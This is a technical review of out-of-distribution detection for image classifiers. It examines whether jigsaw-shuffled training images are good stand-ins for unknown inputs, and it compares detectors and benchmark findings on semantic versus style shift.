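# Jigsaw-shuffled images as stand-ins for unknown inputs in out-of-distribution detection

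## What the detector must do, and how a jigsaw image is made

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a model's training data. For an image classifier, which sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such an input is usually a picture of something not on the list. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. The detector should flag the selfie so that the system can reject it or pass it to a person instead of labelling it as food. Missing an unfamiliar input is more dangerous in a self-driving car, because the input may show an obstacle in the road.

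The obvious way to choose a detector's settings is to test them on examples of the inputs it will receive in use, but developers often have no such examples. Some researchers therefore make their own by cutting each training image into tiles and shuffling them. They treat the resulting jigsaw image as a pseudo-OOD image, meaning an artificial outlier. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, did this on the grounds that shuffling destroys the object and that inputs which differ in content are the hardest to detect. Either claim could be true without the other. Even if both are true, a jigsaw image could look nothing like the inputs the detector receives in use.

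### Confidence without familiarity

A neural classifier finishes by computing one number per class, called a logit and written $v_i$ for class $i$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(v_i)}{\sum_k \exp(v_k)}$$

A classifier's output probabilities add up to 1 whatever the input. A classifier for cats and dogs has to divide all its probability between cat and dog, even when the picture shows a horse, because it has no "neither" class.

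The split is often lopsided, so it doesn't give the useful warning that an even split would. The exponential magnifies modest differences between logits, so a logit 3 higher than its rival gives odds of about 20 to 1. Training also widens these differences. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling until the correct class has a probability of 1.0, and Yu and colleagues point out that minimizing it lengthens both the feature vector (the network's internal description of the image) and the weights that multiply it, which sharpens the probabilities. Nothing in the procedure restricts this effect to familiar images. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, repeat a well-known example from earlier work, in which a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise a class probability of 91%.

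Hsu and colleagues trace the problem to the closed-world assumption, the assumption that every input comes from the training distribution. Write $d_{in}$ for the event that it does. What the softmax reports is then a conditional probability:

$$p(y \mid d_{in}, x) = \frac{p(y, d_{in} \mid x)}{p(d_{in} \mid x)}$$

Suppose the horse picture has a 0.1 probability of belonging to the training distribution, and a 0.09 probability of belonging to it and being a dog. Then the probability that it is a dog, given that it belongs to the distribution, is 0.09/0.1 = 0.9. This 90% is correct, but it doesn't measure how likely the picture is to belong to the distribution. That probability is the denominator, which a standard classifier never computes separately.

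An OOD detector supplies a stand-in for that denominator. It computes an OOD score for each input and compares the score with a threshold, then passes inputs on the familiar side to the classifier and flags the rest. Many detectors are post-hoc, meaning they work on a trained network without retraining it, so the classifier's answers on accepted images don't change.

### A new class or a new style

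An input can differ from the training data in its class, its style, or both. Suppose a classifier's training set, the in-distribution (ID) data, consists of photographs of cats and dogs. A photograph of a horse is a semantic shift because it shows a new class in a familiar style. In the notation of Hsu and colleagues, semantic shift means that the classes of the new data, $\{\bar{y}\}$, do not overlap with the training classes, $\{y\}$. A pencil sketch of a cat is a non-semantic shift, which many papers call covariate shift, because only the style is new. A sketch of a horse combines both shifts.

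Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag the sketched cat. Yang and colleagues report that most work in the field counts only new classes as OOD, since a good classifier should recognise the cat despite the change of style. They allow exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a model may have to refuse anything that departs from its training data. Yu and colleagues count both new classes and changes in appearance as OOD, including those caused by different camera settings. Flagging every sketch would therefore be correct under their convention but a mistake under the more common one.

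### Four basic scores

The oldest and simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, $\max_i p_i$, which uses the classifier's confidence as a measure of familiarity. Because of the overconfidence described above, unfamiliar images can still score high, although in practice they tend to score somewhat lower than familiar ones.

ODIN, short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks", modifies this score in two ways. It divides every logit by a constant $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

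$$S_{ODIN}(x) = \max_i \frac{\exp(v_i/T)}{\sum_k \exp(v_k/T)}$$

With $T = 1000$, a common choice, the exponential no longer exaggerates differences between logits, so all the probabilities lie close together and the score depends essentially on the gap between the largest logit and the average one. ODIN also shifts each pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, because the scores of ID images tend to rise more than those of OOD images.

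The energy score uses all the logits at once. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023), the supplement to the paper by Yu and colleagues, gives the formula as

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k \exp(v_k)$$

Lower energy means a more familiar image. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, while energy also depends on their overall level. For example, logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the same maximum softmax probability as logits of 0, −3 and −4, 0.94, but their energies are about −4.07 and −0.07.

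The Mahalanobis score reads the network's internal layers instead of its final output. For layer $\ell$, with features $f^\ell(x)$, it finds the nearest class average $\mu_i^\ell$ while allowing for how widely, and in which directions, the training features spread (their covariance $\Sigma_\ell$):

$$S^\ell(x) = \max_i \; -\left(f^\ell(x)-\mu_i^\ell\right)^{\!\top} \Sigma_\ell^{-1} \left(f^\ell(x)-\mu_i^\ell\right)$$

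The full method takes a weighted sum of the layers' scores. The original version learns the weights from a small set of ID and OOD images, which is one of the steps a developer without OOD images can't carry out.

### Measuring a detector

Nearly every experiment uses two metrics. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the detector scores a random ID image as more familiar than a random OOD image. Random guessing gets 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. AUROC doesn't require a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparisons but a little less representative of practice, where someone has to set one.

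FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. "Positive" here means "accepted as ID", so a false positive is an OOD image that the detector accepts, and a lower FPR95 is better. For example, if a detector accepts 950 of 1,000 ID images and 300 of 1,000 OOD images at the same threshold, its FPR95 is 30%. Some papers instead report the true negative rate at that threshold (TNR at 95% TPR), which is 100% minus FPR95, or 70% in this example.

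A detector can look better by one measure than by the other. Hsu and colleagues tested the maximum softmax probability on a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with street-number images from the SVHN dataset as outliers. AUROC was 88.1%, which sounds respectable, but TNR at 95% TPR was 40.5%, so the detector accepted 59.5% of the outliers as familiar inputs.

Neither measure depends on how common outliers are, but their frequency matters to users. If 100 of 10,000 incoming images are OOD, the detector with an FPR95 of 30% catches 70 of them and raises 495 false alarms.

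### Why the real outliers are missing

Developers rarely know what inputs their classifier will receive beyond those it was built for. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring using jigsaw puzzles for out-of-distribution detection*, note that a dataset representing all possible future outliers is hard to obtain, and that in some settings no outlier dataset is available at all. Part of the difficulty is the size of the inputs, since even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Hsu and colleagues call it generally intractable to sample from every distribution that such an input might come from. Any outlier dataset that someone does assemble covers only a small part of the possibilities, chosen by the collector, and a detector may adapt to that selection.

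Early methods sidestepped the issue in their experiments. As first published, ODIN picked the nudge size $\varepsilon$ from 21 candidates by trying each on a half-and-half mixture of ID and OOD images. It repeated the search for every OOD dataset in the benchmark, so the detector had a separate setting for each kind of outlier it was tested on. Hsu and colleagues compared those results, which they took from an earlier paper using the same type of network, with a version of ODIN that uses no outliers for tuning. For a CIFAR-10 network and resized pictures from TinyImageNet, FPR95 was 7.6% with outlier tuning and 48.1% without. For a CIFAR-100 network (100 classes) and SVHN, the figures were 29.4% and 64.7%. But for the CIFAR-100 network and TinyImageNet, the version without outlier tuning did better, at 40.6% against 57.4%. Still, much of the original method's advantage on CIFAR-10 seems to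 have come from knowing the outliers in advance.

This comparison is between tuning and no tuning, so it does not directly measure what happens when a developer tunes on one outlier set and then encounters another. Another result from the same experiments comes closer. On the CIFAR-100 network, a Mahalanobis detector with equal layer weights rejected all the Gaussian noise (an FPR95 of 0%) but accepted 68.4% of cropped scene photographs from the LSUN dataset, so testing it on noise alone would have been very misleading. Yang and colleagues report a similar dependence for outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be unsure on a set of outlier images in the hope that it will also be unsure on new ones. They found that its performance can depend heavily on how the training outliers relate to the real ones.

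So developers fall back on substitutes, of which there are four main sorts:

- Noise consists of random pixel values, which cost nothing to make and resemble no photograph.
- Unrelated datasets supply real pictures of other things, provided that none of their classes overlap with the training classes.
- Held-out classes come from the developer's own collection, as when a network learns six of the ten digits and the other four play the unknowns.
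- Altered training images start from the ID data and damage it, for instance by blurring, flipping, mixing or shuffling.

Altered images have an advantage over the other stand-ins because a developer's training set already supplies the raw material in the right format and quantity. The supplement by Yu and colleagues covers blurred and upside-down images, as well as jigsaws on 2 by 2, 3 by 3 and 9 by 9 grids. They chose the 3 by 3 grid for their method.

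### Cutting and shuffling

Jigsaw puzzles came into computer vision as a way to train networks without human labels. In *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, Noroozi and Favaro (2016) shuffled nine tiles from an image and trained a network to identify which shuffle they had applied. They reasoned that a network can only do this well if it learns what the parts of an object look like and how they fit together. They then reused the learned features for image classification and object detection. Researchers only later used shuffled images as stand-ins for unknown inputs.

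For a 3 by 3 grid, making a jigsaw image takes four steps.

1. Take a training image of, say, 225 by 225 pixels and cut it into nine tiles of 75 by 75.
2. Number the tiles from 1 to 9, row by row from the top left.
3. Draw an order at random, for example (3, 1, 2, 9, 5, 4, 8, 7, 6), which is Noroozi and Favaro's own illustration.
4. Put the tiles back into the grid in that order without rotating them, so that tile 3 lands in the top left corner, tile 1 to its right, and so on.

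Nine tiles have 9! = 362,880 possible orders. Each tile has a one in nine chance of landing in its original place, so on average one tile stays in place. In the example it is tile 5, in the centre. About 37% of the orders move every tile. The chance that a shuffle leaves the picture unchanged is negligible on this grid, but it is 1 in 24 on a 2 by 2 grid. Kornia, an image-processing library, has an option that prevents unchanged pictures.

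The side of the image is usually not a multiple of three, so the image does not divide evenly into a 3 by 3 grid. The networks in the 2022 experiments by Yu and colleagues take images of 32 by 32 or 224 by 224 pixels, and both sizes leave a remainder of two. Published code handles this in different ways. Kornia rounds the tile size down. Its source code includes a comment about whether to lose one pixel and resize when a 100 by 100 image is split on a 3 by 3 grid, or to raise an error. The code does not resize, and its last step requires the full height and width, so it fails on an ordinary colour image of that size. *Split and shuffle*, a short public script by velikodniy (2019), first checks that the image divides evenly and rejects it if not.

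*RandomGridShuffle*, the equivalent operation in Albumentations, accepts uneven tiles. Its source code splits the height and width separately and shuffles the resulting lengths, and a helper function then exchanges only tiles of the same shape. If each side of a 32 by 32 pixel image is split into lengths of 11, 11 and 10, the grid contains four tiles of 11 by 11, two of 11 by 10, two of 10 by 11 and one of 10 by 10. For a given set of borders, only 4! × 2! × 2! × 1! = 96 of the 362,880 orders of nine tiles are then possible. The smallest tile can never move, and on average four of the nine tiles stay where they were. Two experiments described as using "3 by 3 jigsaws" may therefore use images with quite different amounts of disorder.

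When the tiles do fit, shuffling moves pixels without changing their colours. The content of each tile stays the same, and so does the image's colour histogram, which counts how many pixels have each colour. (Cropping the image first or resizing it afterwards would change the histogram slightly.) Shuffling does change the layout and every outline that crossed a border between tiles. How much this damages the object depends on the picture. A dog that fills the frame is split into scattered pieces, while a small bird inside one tile stays whole, and a close-up of gravel looks much the same before and after.

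Shuffling also adds seams, straight lines along which colours and contours can break off abruptly. A 3 by 3 grid has twelve internal borders between tiles. After a random shuffle, an average of eleven become seams, and one still joins two tiles along the same edges as in the original image.

A network can solve the puzzle by matching edges and colours across the tile borders, without learning anything about objects. To discourage this, Noroozi and Favaro cut a tile of 64 by 64 pixels from a random position inside each 75 by 75 cell, which left an average gap of 11 pixels between neighbours. Their network processed each of the nine tiles separately before combining the results, whereas a classifier that receives a jigsaw as a pseudo-OOD image gets the assembled picture, seams included. If the classifier responds differently to the jigsaw than to the original, the cause may be the broken object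 or the new straight edges.

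## Controlled tests of which shift is hardest to detect

Researchers who use jigsaw images rely on the claim that new content is the hardest change to detect. The experiment usually cited for this claim comes from *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu et al., 2020), which found new classes harder to detect than new styles. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the detector, and later tests with other classes and styles sometimes reverse the order.

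### The DomainNet experiment

DomainNet contains images of 345 classes in several styles. Hsu and colleagues used the four styles that had class labels at the time: photographs, sketches, infographics and rough line drawings from the Quickdraw set. They split the classes by index number into half A (173 classes) and half B (172 classes), then trained a ResNet-34, a convolutional network with 34 layers, only on the photographs in half A. It classified 73.6% of photographs from those classes correctly.

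The other combinations served as outliers. Photographs of half B have new classes in the familiar style, sketches of half A have familiar classes in a new style, and sketches of half B have both changes. Hsu and colleagues also tested random noise.

They compared four detectors, none of which used outliers for tuning. Three were the maximum softmax probability (the baseline), ODIN and Mahalanobis. The fourth, DeConf-C*, was their own, and it builds on the quotient they used to explain overconfidence. Each logit becomes a division inside the network:

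$$f_i(x) = \frac{h_i(x)}{g(x)}$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the cosine similarity between the image's features and a weight vector for class $i$, and $g(x)$ is a number between 0 and 1 computed from the same features. Training uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss. When a training image is unusual and its $h_i$ is small, the network can still lower the loss by shrinking $g$, which increases $h_i/g$. This reduces how much training pushes $h_i$ up, so $h_i$ can stay small for unusual images. The detector therefore discards $g$ and uses the largest $h_i$ as its score. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't guarantee that $h_i$ and $g$ will behave this way. The asterisk stands for a small ODIN-style change to the image's pixels. They chose the size of this change from six candidates, picking the one that raised the scores of ID validation images most.

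The AUROC figures, in per cent and averaged over three runs, were as follows.

| Test images | What is new | Baseline | ODIN | Mahalanobis | DeConf-C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, half B | class | 75.1 | 69.9 | 53.6 | 69.8 |
| Sketches, half A | style | 75.5 | 80.7 | 59.5 | 84.5 |
| Sketches, half B | both | 81.8 | 85.7 | 60.4 | 89.1 |
| Infographics, half A | style | 79.6 | 82.7 | 81.5 | 89.0 |
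| Infographics, half B | both | 82.1 | 85.3 | 80.9 | 90.9 |
| Quickdraw, half A | style | 78.8 | 96.4 | 67.4 | 96.9 |
| Quickdraw, half B | both | 80.5 | 96.9 | 66.1 | 97.4 |
| Uniform noise | both | 54.7 | 75.6 | 99.8 | 99.3 |
| Gaussian noise | both | 71.3 | 95.5 | 99.9 | 99.4 |

Hsu and colleagues concluded that a new class alone is hardest to detect, a new style alone is easier, and the two together are easiest. DeConf-C* fits this order well, with an FPR95 of 86.0% for photographs of new classes and 62.5% for sketches of known classes.

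The baseline scores almost the same on the first two cases, at 75.1% and 75.5%, though its FPR95 differs somewhat more, at 84.7% and 79.9%. DeConf-C* beats the baseline by 9 points on sketches of known classes but does 5.3 points worse on photographs of new ones. So most of DeConf-C*'s gap between the two shifts comes from its improvement at detecting changes in style.

Noise changes both content and style, so the ranking implies it should be easy to detect, yet the baseline did worse on uniform noise (54.7%) and Gaussian noise (71.3%) than on new classes. ODIN's AUROC was higher on uniform noise than on new classes, but at the 95% threshold it rejected only 5.4% of the noise, compared with 15.4% of the new-class photographs. Mahalanobis rejected all the noise but performed close to chance on new classes. It also did slightly worse on Quickdraw and infographic images when their classes were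 new as well, so two shifts are not always easier to detect than one.

Detection also depends on the size of the change. With DeConf-C*, AUROC for a new style alone ranges from 84.5% for sketches to 96.9% for Quickdraw. A milder style, such as slightly blurred photographs, might well have scored below the 69.8% for new classes. The experiment also split the classes by index number, which did not control how closely the new classes resembled the known ones. It therefore compares one set of new classes with three rather drastic styles, without measuring the two kinds of change on a common scale.

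### New photographs against old objects in new styles

A fair test of new classes needs images that differ from the training data in class and as little else as possible. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built one for ImageNet-1K, the standard training collection of 1,000 classes. They took the outliers from its parent collection, ImageNet-21K, which was gathered by the same process. They excluded any class that contains an ImageNet-1K class or belongs to one, such as "frozen dessert", which contains the ImageNet-1K class ice cream. They also dropped every class listed under "organism" in WordNet, the dictionary behind ImageNet's labels, because its biological categories overlap inconsistently. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand to avoid pairs that people confuse in photographs, such as viola and violin, and another six hours reviewing the images. The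 final dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

They ran nine post-hoc detectors on 13 convolutional networks. On average, the maximum softmax probability separated the new classes in ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet-1K with an AUROC of 79.8%, and the best of the other eight methods reached 80.7%. The differences were larger on OpenImage-O, an older outlier set from another source. There, ASH-B, which removes most of a network's activations before scoring, reached 90.1%, against 84.6% for the maximum softmax probability. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B scored 79.5%, slightly below the maximum softmax probability. Some of the apparent progress in detecting new classes may therefore have been progress in detecting that the images came from a different source.

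Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also compared the two shifts directly by measuring how often a detector rates a photograph of a new class as less familiar than a restyled picture of a known one. An AUROC below 50% means that the detector usually rates the restyled picture as less familiar. Against sketches, all nine detectors were below 50%, from 46.4% for the maximum softmax probability down to 26.3% for KNN, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the nearest training images. Against ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renditions, the range was 48.0% to 35.0%. This is stronger support for Hsu and colleagues than their own table gives, because it covers more detectors and networks and a cleaner set of new classes.

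The results differed for ImageNet-C, which applies noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage to photographs of known classes. Five of the nine detectors scored above 50% against these images, and maximum softmax probability scored highest, at 55.5%. For these five, intact photographs of new classes were slightly easier to flag than corrupted photographs of known classes.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested whether the artistic renditions were easier to detect only because they were further from the training data than the new classes were. They divided each set into 100 groups by visual distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K image, measured with a network trained without labels on a separate collection. At similar distances, the energy score and two newer scores, ViM and ReAct, still detected the renditions better than the new classes. Distance alone therefore does not explain the difference,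 though the comparison relies on a single network's measure of distance.

A small change of style can lower an image's familiarity ranking under some scores, as one photograph of an ostrich shows. Every score tested ranked the original as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. After a moderate zoom, the classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence, which ranked the photograph above 95.3% of those images. The energy score ranked it above only 83.7% of them, and ViM and ReAct above about 61%.

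Some of this sensitivity exists even without training. The researchers applied seven detectors to five networks with random weights. The detectors should have performed at chance, because these networks had not been trained on any images. They did on ImageNet-OOD, but they tended to flag blurred photographs as unfamiliar and accept noisy ones as familiar. A detector can therefore separate images by their raw statistics, without any information about the classifier's training data.

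### When a damaged photograph is the harder case

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) made a broader comparison in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. Open-set recognition is a neighbouring field that tries to identify new classes while classifying the known ones. Its tests usually hold back some classes from a single dataset, whereas OOD detection tests usually bring in a different dataset. Wang and colleagues ran methods from both fields on both kinds of test, then built a larger benchmark that separates the two shifts.

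The new classes were absent from ImageNet-1K and were divided into easy and hard ones by their similarity to the known classes. The new styles came from ImageNet-C (corrupted photographs) and ImageNet-R (artistic renditions). With a ResNet-50 and the maximum softmax probability, AUROC was 64.6% for corrupted photographs, 75.0% for hard new classes, 80.2% for easy new classes and 80.5% for artistic renditions. The energy score gave the same order, from 68.1% for corrupted photographs to 87.0% for renditions, so the hardest and easiest shifts to detect were both non-semantic.

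The similarity of new classes to the training classes also had a large effect. With the maximum logit as the score, moving from easy to hard new classes lowered AUROC from 88.3% to 79.3% for bird species and from 94.0% to 82.2% for car models. These drops of 9 and 12 points are larger than most of the gaps between a new class and a new style that Hsu and colleagues found with their baseline.

A corrupted photograph can be hard to detect because nothing important about it has changed. Under the more common definition of OOD, failing to flag such an image is not a fault if the classifier still recognises what it shows. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a measure in which a detector succeeds when it accepts an image the classifier names correctly or flags one the classifier would have got wrong. Averaged over thresholds, the maximum softmax probability scored 0.661 on this measure and the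 energy score 0.655, although the energy score had been better at detecting corruption.

In the same study, training on substitute outliers improved detection on CIFAR-10 but gave little benefit on ImageNet. Outlier exposure with 300,000 random images raised a CIFAR-10 network's average AUROC on six outlier datasets from 93.4% to 98.6%. On ImageNet, exposure to scene photographs raised the maximum logit's AUROC on hard new classes only from 75.1% to 75.6%, and lowered it on corrupted photographs from 67.9% to 61.8%. Wang and colleagues found that detection got worse as the distance between the training outliers and the test outliers grew.

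### Near and far outliers

The terms near-OOD and far-OOD describe how closely outliers resemble the training data. A common near-OOD test trains a network on CIFAR-100 and tests it on CIFAR-10, which has different classes but similar small photographs. Testing a CIFAR-10 network on the house numbers of SVHN is a far-OOD case. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) noted that a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, had already reached an AUROC of about 96% on the first test and over 99.5% on the second. They thought such tests left little room for improvement and set out to make harder ones.

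They defined near-OOD images as visually similar to the training data but different in meaning, shifted images as the reverse, and far-OOD images as different in both respects. To produce near-OOD images, they trained an image generator with two additional terms in its loss:

$$L = L_{gen} + \lambda_p\, D_{visual} - \lambda_s\, I$$

$L_{gen}$ is the generator's usual loss. $D_{visual}$ is the distance between the generated image and training images in the feature layers of a standard network, so minimising it keeps the images visually close. $I$ measures disagreement among several classifiers, and the minus sign rewards it:

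$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

Here, $H$ is entropy (a measure of uncertainty), $p_t$ is the prediction of classifier $t$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average of all $T$ predictions. If one classifier is certain an image shows a dog and another is certain it shows a cat, the average is evenly split although neither is unsure, so $I$ is high. If both predictions are evenly split between dog and cat, $I$ is zero. Mukhoti and colleagues discarded images with too little disagreement, which probably showed a known class, and images with too much, which were too different from the known classes.

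These images were harder for four vision transformers to detect than ImageNet-O, an existing set of new classes. With the entropy of the softmax output as the score, AUROC was 7 to 9 points lower, for example 80.6% instead of 89.2%. The drop was much larger for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, which had an AUROC of 81.0% on SVHN and 79.0% on CIFAR-10 but only 56.4% on the generated images. SVHN is usually labeled far from the training data and CIFAR-10 near, but this network's AUROC differed by only 2 points between them, so these labels are a poor guide to difficulty.

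The experiment does not rank new content against new style, because Mukhoti and colleagues scored their shifted images by a different measure. They used calibration error, which is the gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. For one transformer, this error rose from 3.6% on ordinary ImageNet photographs to 26.2% on the shifted ones. The increase shows overconfidence on restyled images, but calibration error does not measure whether a detector would flag them.

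Mukhoti and colleagues observed that the near-OOD images contain patches of the original classes in an odd order, which makes the whole unrecognisable. The images therefore resemble shuffled photographs, although they came from a generator trained to keep images visually close to the training data while making classifiers disagree. This resemblance is encouraging for the jigsaw idea but doesn't test it, because the generator produced whole images under both constraints, whereas random shuffling has no term that keeps the result close to the training data.

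These images also worked well as training outliers. When Mukhoti and colleagues used them for outlier exposure, the ResNet-50's AUROC on TinyImageNet, which it had not seen during training, rose from 79.5% to 84.4%. Using CIFAR-10 instead gave 83.1%, and SVHN gave only 80.0%.

All these tests treat each shift as either present or absent. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead measured the degree of both shifts. They compared asking when an image becomes OOD to asking how many grains one can remove from a heap before it stops being a heap. Their measure used CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. They learned a transformation that divides CLIP's description of an image into a content half and a style half, using pairs of sentences in which only the object or only the style changed. The content half alone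 classified 67.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, close to the 70.1% for the full description. The style half classified 7.3% correctly, so the separation is good but imperfect.

Long and colleagues then sorted 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21K into eight levels of content change and eight of style change. For most detectors on a ResNet-50, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points between the smallest and largest content change. With the maximum softmax probability, it rose by 5.6 points per level of content change and fell by 2.0 points per level of style change. The images whose content had changed least were therefore the hardest to detect. For two of the eight detectors, GradNorm and RankFeat, AUROC rose by only 1.3 and 0.8 points per level of content change.

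The effect of style seems to contradict Hsu and colleagues, who found new classes easier to detect as sketches than as photographs. Long and colleagues repeated the test with generated images in 51 styles, including papercut and stained glass. For five of the eight detectors, AUROC now rose with the change of style. Their explanation is that moderate changes, such as lower resolution, obscure the content the detector needs, while extreme styles are themselves unfamiliar. If so, detection does not get steadily harder as style changes more, and a benchmark can show either trend depending on the range of changes it covers.

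Bad labels also account for part of the difficulty of near-OOD tests. ImageNet-21K's "African bush elephant" is nominally a different class from ImageNet-1K's "African elephant", but a detector that accepts the first as the second has hardly failed. A photograph labelled "athlete" may show a T-shirt, which is an ImageNet-1K class. Long and colleagues report an AUROC of 68.0% for the maximum softmax probability on all of ImageNet-21K and 79.5% on the part with larger content changes and fewer labelling errors. Labelling errors can't explain the whole 11.5-point difference, because larger changes are easier to detect anyway.

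### New classes that leave the output unchanged

*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, goes further and argues that some new classes are undetectable in principle from a classifier's output. Suppose each image has two features, and that dogs centre on (2, 0) and cats on (−2, 0). Only the first feature separates them. The authors prove that, under mild training assumptions, a linear classifier's weight on the second feature shrinks to zero. Now suppose a new class, horses, centres on (2, 5), far from both known classes but with the same first coordinate as dogs. The classifier's outputs for horses then have exactly the same distribution as its outputs for dogs, so no score computed from the output can tell the two apart.

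In general, if $\mu_1, \ldots, \mu_k$ are the centres of the known classes, the semantic difference space is

$$S = \mathrm{span}\{\mu_1-\mu_2,\; \ldots,\; \mu_{k-1}-\mu_k\}$$

The subspace $S$ contains all the directions in which the known classes differ. The converged classifier cannot detect a new class whose centre differs from a known one only outside $S$. The proof assumes a linear classifier and classes with the same spread in every direction (Gaussian distributions with identity covariance). A second theorem covers nonlinear classifiers but needs other strong assumptions, such as independent inputs, so it is presented as a conceptual extension and not a full account of deep networks.

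Their dog experiment used 100 breeds from ImageNet. They trained one network to treat all the breeds as a single class, alongside 99 classes of other things, and another to treat each breed as its own class. They then tested both on 26 breeds that neither had seen. With the maximum softmax probability, AUROC was 51.4% for the first network and 74.0% for the second. The test images were the same, so the difference came from the training data and what each network had to learn from it. Training with a single "dog" class does little to preserve the features that distinguish a new breed, and arguably a new breed isn't OOD for that network at all.

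Long and colleagues also returned to DomainNet, with a design that improves on the original in one respect. They trained on 300 classes in five styles and held out 50 classes and the sixth style. They repeated this with three different held-out styles, choosing the classes again each time. The results below are for a ResNet-50 and the maximum softmax probability.

| Held-out style | Accuracy on known classes in that style | AUROC, new classes | AUROC, new style |
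|---|---|---|---|
| Quickdraw | 14.5% | 75.1% | 80.4% |
| Infographics | 21.9% | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| Clip art | 61.7% | 73.1% | 53.0% |

With Quickdraw held out, new classes are harder to detect than the new style, as Hsu and colleagues found. With infographics the two are equally hard, and with clip art the new style is much harder. The second column suggests this is because the classifier already recognises clip art, so a clip-art dog produces much the same output as a photographed one. It fails to recognise most Quickdraw drawings, so its outputs on them are more unusual. Generalising well to a style therefore makes that style harder to detect. The clip-art result also depends on the detector. KNN, which uses the features directly, scored higher on the new style (73.7%) than on new classes (64.5%).

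When the researchers trained the network to name the style instead of the object, AUROC dropped to about 51% for new classes and rose to 94.8% for Quickdraw as a new style. The training labels determine what counts as "content" for a detector.

A weakness of this theory is that it could explain any outcome. If a detector catches a new style, one can always say that the style reached into the semantic difference space, as the paper does for Quickdraw. Classification accuracy on the new style provides a separate measurement, but three styles are a small sample. The dog experiment is better evidence because it changes the training labels while keeping the test images fixed.

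### Current transformers and vision-language models

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, and the field has since moved towards transformers and vision-language models such as CLIP. Several papers follow the convention that a detector should flag the horse but accept the sketched cat. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) presents three benchmarks designed around that goal, and *ClusterMine* (2025), which describes a CLIP-based detector, adopts it too. *OODBench* (2026) applies the distinction between the two shifts to large vision-language models. *ΔEnergy* (2025) combines both aims in one score for such models and reports AUROC gains of 10% to 25% over recent methods. These results don't directly show which shift is harder to detect.

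Style remains a serious obstacle to finding new classes. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) reports tests of two transformers, ViT-Tiny and Swin-T, on five outlier datasets, using clean images and images with 15 kinds of corruption at the highest severity. For Swin-T with the energy score, AUROC fell from 89.8% on clean images to 68.4% on corrupted ones, and FPR95 rose from 41.1% to 80.3%. For ViT-Tiny with the maximum softmax probability, AUROC fell from 79.8% to 57.0%. Under corruption, a new detector that adapts during use beat the best existing CLIP-based method by 12 points, so a vision-language model does not remove the problem by itself. Newer architectures thus follow the pattern that Long and colleagues found for moderate style changes, in which degrading an image makes a new class harder to recognise as new.

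### Why a familiar-looking photograph can hide a new class

The early layers of a convolutional network respond to edges, colours and small textures, and the later layers respond to combinations of these that help separate the training classes. Features learned from photographs of dogs and cats will respond to much of a photograph of a horse, which also tends to contain hair, legs, eyes, grass, daylight and a blurred background. The new class shows up only in how these features combine, and the network never had to learn the combinations that make a horse.

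Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the strongest activation after each of its four blocks. In the early blocks, images of the other six classes produced nearly the same distribution of activations as new images of the known classes, and the distributions began to separate only later in the network. Activations for SVHN's street numbers were very different from those for the known classes early on and became more similar at later layers. The evidence of a new class may therefore be strongest at a different depth from the evidence of a new style, so a detector that uses activations from only one depth can miss either.

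The final layer can also make a photograph of a new animal harder to detect than a drawing. Wang and colleagues found that unfamiliar images tend to produce shorter feature vectors, which is probably why the energy score and the maximum logit did well in their tests. A drawing without photographic texture may leave many learned features inactive and so produce a short vector. A photograph of a new animal can activate enough of the features it shares with known classes to keep the vector long, and if those features match one known class better than the rest, the softmax confidence will be high too.

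The evidence so far supports the original claim only under certain conditions. If a new class resembles the known ones and its photographs come from the same kind of source, it is usually harder for standard detectors to flag than a known class in a drastically different style, such as a sketch. It isn't necessarily harder to flag than a corrupted photograph or a known class in a style the classifier can already handle. Larger changes of content are generally easier to detect, so the difficulty comes from what the new image still shares with the training data, not from the change of content itself. A jigsaw image will therefore be a hard case only if the shuffled tiles still activate the features of the known classes, and breaking up the object doesn't guarantee that.

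## From destroyed object structure to a hard case

The argument for using jigsaw images as substitute outliers has four steps:

1. Semantic shift is the hardest kind of shift to detect.
2. Shuffling the tiles destroys the object, so it produces a semantic shift.
3. Jigsaw images are therefore hard cases.
4. A detector chosen or trained on hard cases will also handle easier ones.

Yu and colleagues rely on all four when they choose which layer of a network to read. They argue that choosing it with pseudo-OOD images that represent the hardest outliers gives the best results. This only makes sense if whatever works on the hardest outliers also works on the rest.

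### How one result became common knowledge

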